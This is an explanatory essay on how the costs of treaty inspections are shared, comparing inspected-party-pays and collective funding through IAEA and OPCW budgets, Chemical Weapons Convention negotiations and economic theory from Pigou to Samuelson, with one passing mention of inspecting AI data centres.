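# Who Should Pay for Treaty Inspections: Incentive Effects of Charging the Inspected Party or Funding Verification Collectively

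## What inspections cost and the ways to share the bill

In a treaty inspection, officials from outside a country check whether its government is keeping a promise to other governments, such as a promise to build no nuclear weapons or to destroy a stock of nerve gas. The officials need salaries, flights, laboratories and instruments. A treaty can charge these costs to the inspected state, to all member states together, or to whichever state requested the inspection. The choice matters because having to pay can change what a government does. Any agreement that put inspectors into the data centres where companies train advanced AI would face the same choice.

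Much of the experience with paying for treaty inspections comes from two international bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, checks that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. The convention bans chemical weapons and requires states to destroy any they have.

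### From declaration to finding

An inspectorate is the staff that does the checking. Its work usually starts with a declaration, a state's own report of the items, sites or activities that the treaty makes subject to inspection. Declarations can be very detailed. For a plant that once made chemical weapons, OPCW's *Part V Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, an annex to the convention, requires the names of the owners, the names of the companies that have operated the plant since 1 January 1946, and its location down to the building number.

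Inspectors then compare the declaration with what they find on site. OPCW's *Article IV Chemical Weapons* sets out the steps for weapons stocks. A state must give inspectors access to its weapons as soon as it has declared them, and may then move them only to a destruction plant. It submits a detailed plan at least 60 days before each annual round of destruction and reports the results within 60 days of the round's end. Within 30 days of destroying the last weapon, it must certify that all of them have been destroyed. Inspectors and on-site instruments monitor storage and destruction.

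Nuclear inspection, which the IAEA calls "safeguards", has no such end point because reactors and fuel plants keep running. In 2022, the IAEA applied safeguards at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations in 188 countries, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Besides the inspections, analysts study information about each country, laboratories test samples from nuclear sites for traces of undeclared work, and other divisions plan the visits and maintain the equipment. John Carlson and John Tilemann write in The Korea Times (*Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, September 2026) that about 800 inspectors carry out almost 3,000 verification activities in the field each year.

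The inspection process ends with a finding that the declaration holds up or that something is missing or unexplained. Other governments pay for inspections to get that finding, and its value to them depends on how complete the declaration was and how thoroughly the inspectors searched.

### Three kinds of cost

The agency has fixed costs for its headquarters, laboratories, analysts and trained inspectors, which it would bear even in a year with no inspections. Each inspection adds costs for flights, hotels, equipment shipping and sample testing.

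Host costs are the costs of escorts, records, access and lost working time that the inspected state bears, whoever pays the inspectors. Some begin well before inspectors arrive. An Indian legal text on the Chemical Weapons Convention, in the database Indian Kanoon, says that each member must set up or designate a national authority to deal with the OPCW, and that officials must continuously collect data from industrial plants "scattered all over the country". The inspectorate's budget includes none of these host costs, so published figures understate the total cost of verification.

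The OPCW's budget allows a rough comparison of the first two kinds of cost. The OPCW (2025) budgeted €33.2 million for verification in 2026, with 210 inspections of the chemical industry, and €34.2 million in 2027, with 241. Dividing the 2026 sum by the number of industry inspections gives about €158,000 each. But the 31 extra inspections in 2027 add only about €963,000, or €31,000 each. At that rate, the visits themselves account for perhaps a fifth of the verification budget, and the rest is the cost of having an inspectorate at all. This estimate is crude because pay, prices and other verification work also change from year to year, and the verification budget covers more than industry. Still, the gap is wide enough that a fee covering only the added cost of each visit would leave most of the bill for somebody else.

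### Three rules for paying

Under an inspected-party-pays rule, the inspected state or facility reimburses the inspectorate for the cost of the inspection. Under collective funding, all members pay into a common budget that funds inspections, whether or not inspectors ever visit them. Each member legally owes a share, called its assessed contribution, and most organisations set these shares by the United Nations scale, which is based on ability to pay. Under a requester-pays rule, the state that requests or carries out an inspection pays for it.

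These rules settle who pays, which is separate from whether the amount grows when there is more to inspect. The marginal charge is the extra amount a state pays for one more declared site or inspection. Under a fixed contribution, it is close to zero.

Suppose an agency spends €10 million a year on fixed costs and €50,000 on each inspection, and it inspects 100 declared sites once a year, for a total of €15 million. One member has ten of the sites and an assessed share of 10 per cent, so under collective funding it owes €1.5 million. If the members shared only the fixed costs and each state paid for inspections of its own sites, the same member would owe €1 million towards the fixed costs and €500,000 for its ten inspections, so its total bill would still be €1.5 million.

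Then the government discovers an eleventh site that it ought to declare. Under collective funding, the agency's spending rises by €50,000, and the government's share is €5,000. (If the members have already fixed the year's budget, its share doesn't rise until the next one.) If the inspected party pays, the government owes the whole €50,000. Hosting the inspection costs it another €20,000 under either rule, so the eleventh site costs it €25,000 under collective funding and €70,000 when the inspected party pays. If another state requested the inspection under a requester-pays rule, that state would pay the €50,000 and the government would pay only its €20,000 in host costs.

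Charging the inspected party does not have to produce this jump. Members could charge every state with at least one declared site a flat annual fee. The inspected states would still pay for everything, but the eleventh site would add nothing to the bill. Much of the argument about charging concerns marginal charges, so a flat fee avoids some of it.

### How the IAEA pays for inspections

The IAEA funds verification collectively. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) lists a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026. Nuclear verification, by far the largest programme, receives €171.4 million of this, or 39 per cent of the operational part of the budget. Governments also contribute voluntarily. Mayhew and Kirsten's *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* explains that these contributions can support research on safeguards technology or training, but the inspections themselves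 must be funded from the regular budget.

A member's share of the IAEA's budget is based on the UN scale, which starts from each country's share of world income and adjusts it for debt and population, so the number of reactors a country runs doesn't affect its share. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) corrects the UN rates for differences in membership. The largest payer's rate rises from 22 to 25 per cent, the smallest payers' rates stay the same, and all other rates fall by about 4 per cent. A country that pays 1 per cent of the UN's budget therefore has a base rate of about 0.96 per cent at the IAEA, or roughly €1.66 million of the €172.4 million that members owe for safeguards in 2026. The one important departure from these base rates is shielding, which limits what poorer members pay towards safeguards and requires 32 other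 members to make up the difference.

Members held the 2026 budget at its 2025 level in cash terms, without the usual adjustment for rising prices. This is a reduction of 3.8 per cent a year from what the agency had first proposed. The draft for 2027 omits the adjustment again, as the G-77 and China (2026), a bloc of developing countries, pointed out in May. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) accepted the draft for the sake of consensus but warned that a run of such budgets "will not be sustainable over time". Meanwhile, the amount of nuclear material and the number of facilities under safeguards are still growing.

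### How the OPCW uses two rules in one treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention divides the bill according to what is inspected. For weapons, it uses a form of inspected-party-pays known here as possessor pays. Article IV(16) makes each state pay for destroying its own chemical weapons. The state must "also meet the costs of verification of storage and destruction", unless the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, decides otherwise. There is a built-in exception for possessors that already inspect each other under a separate agreement. If the Council judges that agreement good enough, it can limit the OPCW to the checks still needed, and all members pay for those on the UN scale.

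Article V(19) of the treaty, as posted online by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), also requires a state to pay for destroying its chemical weapons production facilities and for verification under Article V, unless the Council decides otherwise. States may ask to convert a facility to peaceful use instead of destroying it, and *Information About the Convention*, a guide from India's national authority (NACWC), says they bear the cost of conversion too.

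All members share the remaining costs. Under Article VIII(7), they pay for the organisation's activities on the UN scale, adjusted for differences in membership, a rule the OPCW (2025) restated when it set its latest contributions. This covers inspections of ordinary chemical plants under Article VI, which address the risk that a legitimate business could make or divert ingredients for weapons. A state that inherited an arsenal is therefore billed for the inspectors who monitor it, while the cost of inspecting a large chemical industry is shared among all members.

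The US assessed contribution barely changed between fiscal years 2018 and 2020, but the amount the country was charged for inspections as a possessor of chemical weapons varied widely. The Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* (2021) gives the assessed contribution as €14.4 million in 2018 and €14.8 million in each of the next two years. Over the same three years, US reimbursements for inspections under Articles IV and V fell from €3.5 million to €352,000, then rose to €972,000.

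The possessor-pays rule is still law, but it now raises very little money. The United States was due to finish destroying its stockpile by 2023, and once the weapons are gone there is no storage or destruction left to verify. Members together owe €80.0 million of the OPCW's €82.9 million budget for 2026 in assessed contributions. Reimbursements under Articles IV and V are estimated at €247,835, about 0.3 per cent of the budget. In Syria, where inspectors still have weapons work to do, the OPCW relies mainly on voluntary contributions, which fit none of the three rules.

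Collective funding also requires someone to decide how many inspections to buy, which OPCW members do when they negotiate the budget. In *Agenda 10(e)*, a statement to the Executive Council, India objected to the cut to 210 industry inspections in 2026. It wanted to keep the usual 241 and argued that the organisation could afford them without a larger budget. Even after members approve a budget, the money may not arrive. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the OPCW was short of a quarter of its money for the year in November 2026, largely because the United States had not paid in full.

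### Where the two sides part

People who want to charge the inspected party and people who prefer collective funding can agree on all of this arithmetic, but they disagree about how governments and inspectors respond to it.

If joining a treaty brings a large inspection bill, a state may stay out, and then nobody inspects it at all. But the bill may be too small compared with the state's other reasons for joining or refusing to change its decision. A government that must pay €70,000 to declare an eleventh site has some reason to leave it off the list, but it is not clear that sums of this size matter much compared with the risk of getting caught. Inspectors might also go easy on a state whose payments keep them employed. How far that happens may depend on whether the state can choose its inspectors or withhold the money when it dislikes a finding.

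Collective funding may lead to overinspection or leave the inspectorate short of money. A member that pays only a small share of the cost of each visit may push for more visits than the added assurance is worth, especially when someone else bears the hosting costs. Members may also free-ride, benefiting from the security that verification provides while paying less than their share or nothing, which leaves the inspectorate with too little money to do its job.

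There is also disagreement about what is fair, which cost figures can't settle. It seems reasonable to charge a state that holds dangerous things, because it has created the need for inspectors. But the inspection makes every other state safer, including those with nothing to inspect, which seems a good reason for them to pay too.

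## The case for charging the inspected party, and whether "the polluter pays" fits verification

The main argument for charging the inspected party is that it encourages disarmament. If a government keeps a stock of nerve gas, other countries need inspectors to watch it. The government has a stronger reason to get rid of the stock if it pays for the inspections itself than if others pay most of the bill. The general principle, called risk-creator-pays here, is that whoever creates a danger should pay for controlling it. Its best-known form is "the polluter pays".

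### From Pigou to the OECD

The British economist Arthur Pigou set out the underlying idea in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). In one of his examples, sparks from railway engines damage the woods beside the line. The railway counts coal and wages when deciding how many trains to run, but not the burnt trees, because they belong to someone else. So it runs more trains than it would if it owned the woods. Pigou proposed a tax to correct this, which later economists set equal to the uncounted damage. With the tax, the railway can still run any train that is worth more than its full cost, including the damage to the woods.

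In 1972 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) recommended the polluter-pays principle to its members, which were mostly rich market economies. Polluters were to pay for the measures that public authorities required to keep the environment in an acceptable state, so that the prices of their goods would reflect the cost. Governments were not to cover this cost with subsidies that distorted trade. The principle was narrower than Pigou's tax, because a factory had to pay for its filters but not for the damage that remained after it had fitted them.

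Charging for treaty inspections is closer to the OECD's version of the polluter-pays principle. Nobody knows how to price the harm done by the existence of a nerve gas stockpile, but an inspectorate knows fairly well what it spends on monitoring one. Unlike a filter that reduces smoke, though, an inspection doesn't make the nerve gas any less poisonous.

### Adding the cost of enforcement

A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, two American scholars of law and economics, dealt with enforcement costs directly in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines* (1992). They asked how large a fine should be when catching and fining people also costs money. In its simplest form, their answer is:

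*f* = *h*/*p* + *k*

Here *f* is the fine, *h* is the harm the act causes, *p* is the chance that the authorities detect the act, and *k* is their cost per detected case.

Someone considering the act compares the gain with the expected fine, *pf*. The act costs society *h*, plus a further *k* whenever the authorities catch it, so the average cost is *h* + *pk*. People face the right incentive when the expected fine equals that cost. Setting *pf* equal to *h* + *pk* and dividing by *p* gives the formula. If an act does €100 of harm, the authorities catch one case in four and each case they catch costs them €20, the fine should be €420. An offender then pays €105 on average, €100 for the harm and €5 for enforcement.

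At a declared site the chance of detection is 1, because the inspectors already know where it is. The formula then gives *h* + *k*, the harm plus the cost of the inspection. An inspected-party-pays rule collects only *k*. Its supporters can therefore argue that the rule undercharges the owner of a dangerous stock, who pays nothing for the harm.

The same theory also limits what the inspected party should pay. Polinsky and Shavell argue that a fine should include the costs that rise with the number of cases, but not the fixed costs that the authorities would bear anyway. For a treaty, this means that a state should pay the costs its own inspections add, but not for the headquarters. Those added costs are perhaps a fifth of the OPCW's verification spending, so even a strict application of the theory would leave most of that spending to collective funding.

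The theory also assumes that some harmful acts are worth doing, as when a driver speeds to a hospital. That assumption is reasonable for reactors and chemical factories, which the treaties allow. It suits nerve gas less well, because the Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to destroy all of it, whatever it is worth to them. A charge can affect how soon a state finishes destroying its nerve gas, but not how much it may keep.

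### What a charge should change

In the earlier example, each inspection cost the agency €50,000 and the host €20,000, and one member had ten sites and a 10 per cent share of the budget. Suppose one of those sites is worth €40,000 a year to that member's government. Under collective funding, closing the site saves the government €20,000 in host costs and €5,000 of its contribution, so it keeps the site open, even though inspecting it costs the members €70,000 in total. If the inspected party pays, closing the site saves the government all €70,000, so it does. The members as a group are then €30,000 a year better off, before counting any reduction in danger.

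A flat annual fee would lose most of this effect, because the government would save it only by closing all ten sites.

Inspection costs for weapons awaiting destruction continue until the weapons are destroyed. Kenyon, in *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century*, explains that inspectors seal the stocks and return regularly to check them, then stay permanently at the destruction plant to monitor its work. A state that pays for these inspections has a reason to finish early, which the treaty permits. The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) gave states ten years to destroy their weapons and expressly allowed them to go faster.

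However, the prediction depends on when the charges fall. Suppose it costs €200,000 a year to check a stored stock and €3 million a year, for three years, to watch its destruction. If the government puts off destruction by a year, it pays an extra €200,000 for storage checks but delays €9 million in other charges by a year, which is worth about €350,000 at 4 per cent interest. On inspection costs alone, it gains by waiting. A treaty could avoid this with a narrower rule than "possessor pays", charging possessors for storage inspections and funding destruction inspections from the common budget.

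The inspection bill may also be too small to matter next to the cost of destruction. Moss (2001), in *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, cites estimates of $5 billion to $6 billion for destroying Russia's chemical weapons, and one as high as $13 billion. If Russia had paid $5 million a year for inspections over ten years, it would have spent 1 per cent of the lowest estimate. Russia struggled to fund destruction at all, and President Boris Yeltsin asked other countries to cover at least a fifth of the cost. Charging for inspections does not speed up destruction when a government already wants to go faster but lacks the money.

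### How possessor pays entered the Chemical Weapons Convention

In the late 1980s, during negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, Venezuela wanted governments to settle who would pay before they designed the inspection body any further. Bernauer (1990), in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports that Venezuela said it was worried the cost of a complex inspection system might keep states from joining. He adds that behind this worry was the view that states without chemical weapons could not be obliged to pay for the organisation. Other delegations did not share that view, and by the end of 1989 Venezuela had not repeated it for some time.

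The Soviet Union proposed that all members share administrative costs on the UN scale and that each state pay for operations according to how much routine inspection took place on its territory. This resembles Polinsky and Shavell's division between fixed and variable costs. The proposal would have gone much further than possessor pays, because a country with a large chemical industry would have received a large bill even if it had never owned a chemical weapon. Delegations also expected the sums to be larger than they turned out to be. Some experts thought the organisation would cost several hundred million dollars a year, far more than the OPCW spends today.

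Several options were still open in November 1991, when de Guttry's *The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (1991) described a "heated debate" over financing. By the following June, delegations had accepted the UN scale for most costs, partly to avoid long arguments about shares at every annual session. According to the chairman's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (Conference on Disarmament, 1992), they could not agree only on the cost of verifying destruction.

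Some delegations wanted all members to share that cost too. They argued that verification served everyone's security and that the possessors already had the heavy expense of destroying the weapons. Others, including all the developing countries, answered that sharing the cost would be unacceptable to them and might discourage states from joining. This worry about membership was an argument for charging the inspected party, because a poor country with no chemical weapons might have stayed out if joining meant helping to pay for inspectors at American and Russian depots.

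In the chairman's account of this dispute, neither side argued that a charge would make possessors destroy their weapons sooner. The reasons he gives concern fairness and membership. The treaty is good evidence that governments will accept such a rule, but it doesn't show that they adopted it for the incentives economists would expect it to create.

The chairman's compromise made possessors pay but added the exception for those that inspect each other, with the two largest possessors in mind. The Soviet Union officially reported 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States 29,000, and in 1990 they had signed an agreement to destroy most of their stocks and inspect each other's work. The chairman expected mutual inspection to be cheaper because the two countries could use their own inspectors, equipment and airlines. He thought the OPCW's remaining checks, which all members would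 pay for, would cost little. The bilateral agreement never entered into force, so the OPCW carried out the inspections and billed for them.

The charge was easier to accept because it affected few states. Kenyon notes that negotiators readily accepted inspections of weapons sites, partly because only possessors would have to host them. Likewise, most governments could vote for the charge knowing that they would never pay it, and those that would pay would be paying for a task with an end date.

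Collecting the money proved harder than agreeing on the rule. In late 1999, members owed the OPCW about $5 million in unpaid reimbursements for verification, according to Moss. The UN commission that disarmed Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War had worse funding problems. Iraq was supposed to pay for it, but nobody had arranged a way to make Iraq pay. The commission was close to insolvency for most of its existence, and its head, Rolf Ekéus, spent much of his time asking governments for money.

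### A surcharge on nuclear electricity

*Financing IAEA Verification of the NPT* (Shea, 2006) suggests a surcharge on nuclear electricity, which would charge the industry without charging for each visit. Under the NPT, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections. Shea modelled the surcharge on an American fee of a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, which customers of nuclear power paid towards the disposal of spent fuel. He estimated that a surcharge of 1 per cent on nuclear generating costs would raise $700 million a year from the United States alone, at a time when the IAEA was spending about $120 million a year on verification worldwide.

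The $700 million estimate looks high. American reactors produced roughly 790 billion kilowatt-hours in 2006, so that sum would be 1 per cent of about 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is close to what customers paid for electricity and well above what it cost to run a reactor. Even a fifth of the sum, however, would have exceeded the IAEA's verification spending. Inspection costs so little relative to the size of the electricity industry that a charge hardly anyone would notice could pay for all of it.

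Shea mainly wanted a steady income. Because the surcharge was a percentage of a price, it would rise with inflation and spare governments the regular fight over the budget. He wanted it to fund a much wider programme than inspections, including help for developing countries to start nuclear projects. He left open whether 1 per cent was too much or too little.

The surcharge fits the risk-creator-pays principle only loosely. A utility would pay the same whether inspectors came once a year or every week, so it would have no reason to make its plant easier to inspect. A research reactor that sold no electricity would pay nothing, even if it worried inspectors more than a large power station did. The United States would pay the most, although as a recognised nuclear-weapon state it need not open all its civilian plants to the IAEA. However, because the surcharge would not depend on the number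 of inspections, it would give nobody a reason to avoid them.

Another of Shea's ideas is closer to the OECD's filters. A company that exports a nuclear plant would work out with the IAEA how to inspect it, supply the inspection equipment and include the cost in the selling price. The charge would then arise at the design stage, when the plant's designers could most easily reduce it.

### States that hide what they hold

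A charge on declared weapons falls only on the danger that states admit to. People can usually see or measure a factory's smoke, but a government can hide a weapons stock. If it succeeds, it pays nothing for inspections, and the governments that declared their weapons honestly pay instead.

Polinsky and Shavell's formula addresses this by dividing the harm by the chance of detection. If inspectors find only one hidden stock in four, a state caught with one should pay four times the harm, plus the cost of handling the case. The possessor-pays rule has no such multiplier. Under the Conference on Disarmament's draft, a state that discovers more weapons after its first declaration must report and destroy them under the same cost rule as any other weapons. A state that hid a stock for five years and then claimed to have just discovered it would pay less than one that declared its stock at the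 start, because it would have avoided paying for five years of storage inspections.

Supporters of charging can reply that the inspection bill is not meant to punish cheating. A state caught with hidden weapons may lose its rights under the treaty, and members can take the case to the UN Security Council, so the inspection fees it avoided are minor by comparison. A treaty could also charge the state for those missed inspections. These replies are persuasive where inspectors have a good chance of finding what a state hides. "The polluter pays" is a poor description of the charge when that chance is low, because the charge then falls mainly on honest states.

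A state might also destroy its weapons without telling anyone. Criticising Venezuela's position, Moss argues that if states without weapons paid nothing, some might have quietly disposed of their stocks and never reported them. He mentions "some suspicion" that France and Spain did this before ratifying the convention, but offers no evidence. The risk is much the same under possessor pays. The charge would have helped eliminate the weapons, but other governments would have no way of knowing they were gone, and the purpose of verification is to give them that knowledge.

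The convention leaves some old weapons outside the rule. States may choose not to apply its destruction provisions to weapons that they buried before 1977 or dumped at sea before 1985. After the Second World War, Britain and its allies dumped large quantities of captured German chemical weapons in the Baltic. Moss cites a Danish study of more than 150 cases in which fishermen hauled up chemical agents, mostly mustard gas. This is pollution in the ordinary sense, but the Danish government, rather than the states that dumped the weapons, compensates the fishermen for their lost catch.

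### States that inherited the danger or pose little of it

The party that causes pollution can usually stop it, but the government responsible for leaving weapons somewhere may not be the one that now holds them. Moss reports a belief that India's chemical stock included British mustard-gas shells, left behind when the British army departed in 1947. Under the possessor-pays rule, India is charged for inspecting them. This makes sense if the aim is to get the shells destroyed, because India has them, but it is harder to defend as a matter of responsibility. For weapons that one state abandoned on another's territory, the convention instead makes the state that left them responsible for their destruction. Kenyon explains that China would not have agreed otherwise, because Japan had left large quantities there in 1945.

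Inspections may also serve to reassure others about a state that creates little risk. The number of nuclear inspections depends heavily on how much nuclear material and how many plants a country has, so a country with a large civilian industry, a stable government and no wish for a bomb can receive a great many. Charging it for each inspection would make it pay to address other countries' doubts.

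One reply is that plutonium remains dangerous whatever its present owner intends, since a later government may have other plans. Such a country also looks safe partly because it is inspected. These points seem right, but they mean charging for a capability, and the OECD's principle concerned pollution that a factory was actually producing.

The economist Ronald Coase made a more general objection to Pigou in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He argued that both parties contribute to a harm. Sparks from a railway burn crops because the railway runs trains and because a farmer planted beside the track, and it may be cheaper for the farmer to move the crops. Similarly, an inspection costs money because one state has a plant and other states want to look at it. The owner can reduce the cost by keeping better records or using fewer sites, and the other states can reduce it by asking for fewer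 visits. Charging the owner for everything gives the other states no financial reason to ask for fewer.

Some treaties can make the state that requests an inspection pay part of the cost. Under the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, a state that requests a special inspection of another must pay for it, though Bernauer explains that the treaty's council can shift the cost to the common agency after reading the inspectors' report. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of another member's territory at short notice. If a member abuses this right, the Executive Council must consider whether that member should bear some of the cost, since it caused an unnecessary inspection.

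It is also hard to measure how much risk each state creates. The IAEA's *The Financing of Safeguards* (1990) includes a list of factors that Cuba said could be used when members discussed a new way to share safeguards costs. Among them were possession of nuclear weapons, the number of power plants, the nuclear share of a country's electricity, the percentage of its nuclear facilities under safeguards and the number of days that inspectors spent there. All of these are plausible readings of "the polluter pays", but they rank countries differently. Counting weapons would put the United States and the Soviet Union at the top, counting inspection days would put Japan far above either of them, and using the nuclear share of electricity would single out small countries such as Belgium.

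### States that gain from inspection

An inspected state may benefit considerably from inspection, whereas a factory gains little from its own pollution filter. Mr Törnudd, Finland's representative on the IAEA's Board of Governors, used this point in February 1986 to divide the question into two parts. The IAEA's *The Financing of Safeguards* (1986) records the debate.

Safeguards had a "disarmament aspect", he said, because they helped to restrain the arms race and so benefited every country. On this ground, all members should share the cost according to their capacity to pay, with some relief for poorer ones. But safeguards also had an "industrial aspect", because nuclear trade and public acceptance of nuclear power depended on them. The costs came directly from running nuclear facilities, so governments should treat them as part of the cost of the nuclear fuel cycle, along with mining,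 enrichment and waste. Finland had four power reactors at the time, so the charge it was arguing for would have fallen on its own industry.

The nuclear industry's benefit from inspections is a reason to charge the inspected party, but it differs from Pigou's reason, which is that a polluter harms others and should pay even if it gains nothing. If nuclear companies are customers buying something useful, their bill should depend on what inspection is worth to them, which may be far more than it costs. Charging them is also less likely to drive them away, since without inspections they could not buy fuel or reactors abroad.

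Pakistan wanted richer countries with large nuclear power programmes to bear most of the cost of safeguards, while the Philippines argued that the owners of facilities should pay. In 1990 Italy proposed that the countries given seats on the IAEA's Board for being the most advanced in nuclear technology should pay for the growth of the safeguards programme. It reasoned that being the most advanced meant they must gain the most from nuclear energy.

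Finland did not propose a ratio between its two aspects, and it is hard to see how anyone could calculate one. Costs can be divided neatly by activity, but a single activity can benefit several parties. A laboratory that tests samples, for example, serves both the neighbours who want reassurance and the company that wants to export fuel. If members shared the fixed costs and nuclear operators paid the variable ones, their payments would not reliably match their benefits, so the size of the industrial share would have to be settled by political bargaining.

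### Belgium's bill for states that escaped inspection

Belgium drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same costs, arguing that the states escaping full inspection should pay more. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The recognised nuclear-weapon states don't have to, and they had volunteered only some of their civilian plants. Belgium's representative, Mr Haustrate, called this a "symbolic gesture" in February 1986. In June he told the Board that only one of the facilities under safeguards in those states was sensitive.

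In September 1985, Belgium proposed dividing IAEA members into three groups. The poorer, shielded members would keep paying what the IAEA had charged them for 1976. The 36 full payers would cover the rest of the 1986 safeguards budget, adjusted for inflation. Any growth beyond inflation would be charged to the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, and the Soviet republics of Byelorussia and Ukraine, which had their own seats. Spain co-sponsored the proposal, and Italy and Greece supported it.

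At the IAEA's 1984 rates, if the cost of safeguards had grown by $1 million in real terms, Belgium would have owed about $14,000 of the increase under the existing formula and nothing under Belgium's own formula. The American share would have risen from about $277,000 to about $516,000.

In 1990 Belgium added China to the group of nuclear-weapon states that would pay for growth and published a commentary giving its reasons, which it called economic rather than political. The IAEA's staff had estimated that full safeguards in these states would cost the agency an additional $75 million. In Belgium's experience, an inspected country had to spend at least one dollar for every dollar the agency spent. Belgium concluded that the weapon states were "saving" at least $75 million in host costs by escaping full inspection, and that this justified charging them more.

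By that estimate, full inspection of the weapon states would have more than doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget, which was projected at $57.4 million for 1991. If existing arrangements continued, the agency expected the budget to grow by less than $9 million in real terms, to $66 million by 2000 at 1991 prices. The weapon states would have paid more than half of that growth anyway at the 1984 rates, so Belgium's formula would have moved roughly $4 million a year on to them, a small fraction of what Belgium thought they were saving.

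Belgium treated the $75 million as a measure of unfair advantage, because its nuclear companies had to bear host costs and their competitors in the weapon states mostly did not. The OECD had a similar concern in 1972, when it warned against subsidies that distort trade. But the money was also the price of inspections that might have achieved very little, since safeguards exist to detect a country turning civilian material into weapons, and these countries already had weapons. A state can hardly owe others for avoiding an inspection that nobody needed. The one-to-one ratio was also weak, because Belgium gave no figures to support it.

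The formula would also have created poor incentives. If Japan had opened a new plant, the weapon states would have paid for the extra inspections and Japan would have paid nothing. Belgium wanted the weapon states to accept more inspections, but the formula would have made each one more expensive for them. If Britain had opened another of its plants to inspectors, Britain and the rest of its group would have paid the whole cost. Britain's share of that cost, at 1984 rates, would have risen from about 5 per cent to almost 10.

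The Soviet Union replied that all members benefited from safeguards, whatever their nuclear or industrial status, so all should pay. France and Japan took much the same view. The Board's chairman, Ms Sudirdjo of Indonesia, regretted the deadlock because the sums were extremely small for most countries, and Australia's representative called them "trifling". In September 1986, the Board recommended keeping the old arrangements for another three years. A working group tried again in 1990 and agreed that every member had "the right and the duty to contribute". It also agreed that members would look for criteria to set each country's share, but left the choice for later.

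## The case for collective funding

Supporters of collective funding argue that every member should pay, including those with nothing to inspect, because inspections protect everyone. When inspectors confirm that a country's plutonium is all where it should be, its neighbours have less reason to build weapons of their own, and distant countries are less likely to face a nuclear crisis. The inspected country is only one of many that benefit, so supporters see no reason why it should pay the whole cost.

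### Assurance as a public good

Economists call something a public good, as street lighting commonly is, if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can be shut out. Hammond, in *The Economist as Social Physician*, credits the American economist Paul Samuelson with formulating the idea mathematically in the 1940s and 1950s, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* traces its origins to John Stuart Mill.

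If inspectors find no nuclear material missing in Japan, South Korea can rely on that finding without making it less useful to China. An inspectorate could withhold its reports from a government that hadn't paid, but it couldn't withhold the benefits of deterrence. Inspections discourage countries from trying to build a bomb in secret, so even a government that pays nothing lives in a world with fewer nuclear weapons.

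Some of the benefits of inspections are private, however. Finland argued, in the case of nuclear trade, that inspected companies gain customers and public acceptance. Inspectors' time isn't a public good, since a team in Brazil can't be in Iran on the same day. The economist James Buchanan called the standard definition of a public good "highly restrictive" in Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods*. Hammond describes a similar complaint from Stephen Enke, who pointed out in 1955 that most government services, such as roads and hospitals, get worse for each user as others use them. Samuelson agreed, but replied that purely public and purely private goods were extremes and that almost everything governments do is a blend of them.

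Inspections provide both a private benefit to the inspected state and a shared benefit to all treaty parties. On its own, this would justify charging the inspected state for the private benefit and all parties for the shared one. The case for full collective funding therefore depends on whether the shared benefit is much larger, or whether the inspected state already pays for its private benefit in some other way.

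### How much inspection to buy

People who buy bread eat different loaves, so each person keeps buying until another loaf isn't worth its price to them. With a public good, everyone benefits from the same unit, so its value is the sum of what it is worth to each of them. Samuelson's condition is that the group should keep buying until this sum has fallen to the cost of one more unit. For *n* states:

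*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ = *c*

Here each *v* is what one more inspection is worth to one of the states, and *c* is what the inspection costs.

Suppose state A has a nuclear plant, B is its neighbour and C is further away. As in the earlier example, each inspection costs the agency €50,000 and the host €20,000, or €70,000 in total. Each inspection in a year is worth less than the one before.

| Inspection | Value to A | Value to B | Value to C | Total value | Cost |
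|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €25,000 | €65,000 | €35,000 | €125,000 | €70,000 |
| Second | €20,000 | €50,000 | €25,000 | €95,000 | €70,000 |
| Third | €15,000 | €40,000 | €20,000 | €75,000 | €70,000 |
| Fourth | €10,000 | €30,000 | €10,000 | €50,000 | €70,000 |

No state would pay for even one inspection on its own, because the first is worth at most €65,000 to any of them, less than it costs. As a group, they should buy three, which cost €210,000 and are worth €295,000 to the group, leaving it €85,000 better off.

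The condition determines how many inspections to buy but not who should pay for them. If A paid for all three, the group would still gain €85,000, but A would lose €150,000 while B and C received benefits worth €235,000 without paying. The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed in 1919 that people should pay for a public good in proportion to the value they place on the last unit. Under his rule, A would pay 20 per cent of the cost, B 53 per cent and C 27 per cent. For three inspections, A would owe €42,000, B €112,000 and C €56,000, and each would receive benefits worth more than its payment.

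But A already spends €60,000 on hosting the three inspections, which is more than its €42,000 share. B and C should therefore pay the agency's entire €150,000 and refund A the €18,000 difference. If A needed inspections to buy foreign fuel, its share would rise because the inspections would be worth much more to it.

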